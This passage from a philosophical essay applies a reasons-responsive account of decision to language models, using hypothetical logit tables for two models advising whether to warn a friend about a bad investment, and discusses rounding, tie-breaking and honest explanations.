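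This gives a *reasons-responsive* account of decision for models. A model decides on an answer if the process that produces it would have produced a different one had the relevant facts been suitably different. The process need not respond perfectly, but relevant facts must affect the answer much more than irrelevant ones. Otherwise every near-tie would count as a decision, since adding "please" to the prompt might tip it. The account leaves out Keshet's requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own, so it covers deciding but not moral responsibility.

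Suppose two models advise a user on whether to warn a friend who is about to invest his savings in a failing company. The risk to the friend's savings favours a warning, but the user has promised to keep the company's troubles secret. Assume that each fact simply adds to or subtracts from the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No", and that rounding can move this difference by up to 0.05.

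| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the friend's savings | +4.00 | +0.04 |
| Effect of the promise | −3.97 | −0.01 |
| Difference between "Yes" and "No" | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Difference without the savings | −3.97 | −0.01 |
| Difference without the promise | +4.00 | +0.04 |

Both models have a margin of 0.03, and rounding can change either one's answer from "Yes" to "No". Neither has decided, according to the stability test from the experiments on activations. The reasons-responsive account distinguishes them because removing either fact makes model A give a firm answer in every batch. Rounding can still change model B's answer whatever the facts are, so neither fact makes a reliable difference to its advice.

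Model A resembles Anne, who is torn between two considerations that both matter to her. A compatibilist can say that the model decided for reasons whichever word appears, because both words come from a process that weighed the savings against the promise. The compatibilist must then accept that the same reasons can lead to opposite answers. If rounding produces "No", the model may explain that a promise should be kept. That consideration did count towards "No", so the explanation isn't invented. It becomes false if the model adds that the promise outweighed the savings, because in exact arithmetic it didn't.

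An exact tie makes it even harder to judge commitment from repeated answers. If the two effects in model A were +4.00 and −4.00, the software would break the tie by its fixed convention, perhaps always in favour of "Yes". With deterministic kernels, the model would output "Yes" in all of 1,000 runs. This record would make it look more committed than Stan, though its reasons are as evenly balanced as Anne's. If both effects were zero, the record would be the same, but the model would be more like a shopper in front of identical cans. Only changing the facts can distinguish these cases. In both, the word is selected by the convention rather than by reasons, so it would be accurate to say that the model picked "Yes" from two options, and in the first case that it had reasons for considering each.

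A model can give two answers almost equal logits even when the reasons for them are not balanced. Whether to warn the friend is a hard question, and a sensible adviser might be torn. But in a mathematics problem with one correct answer, all the good reasons favour that answer. A model that gives the right and wrong numbers almost equal logits has responded badly to those reasons, however strong the opposing contributions inside it are. If rounding then leads it to give the right number, it has been lucky, like a student who narrows a question down to two answers and guesses correctly.
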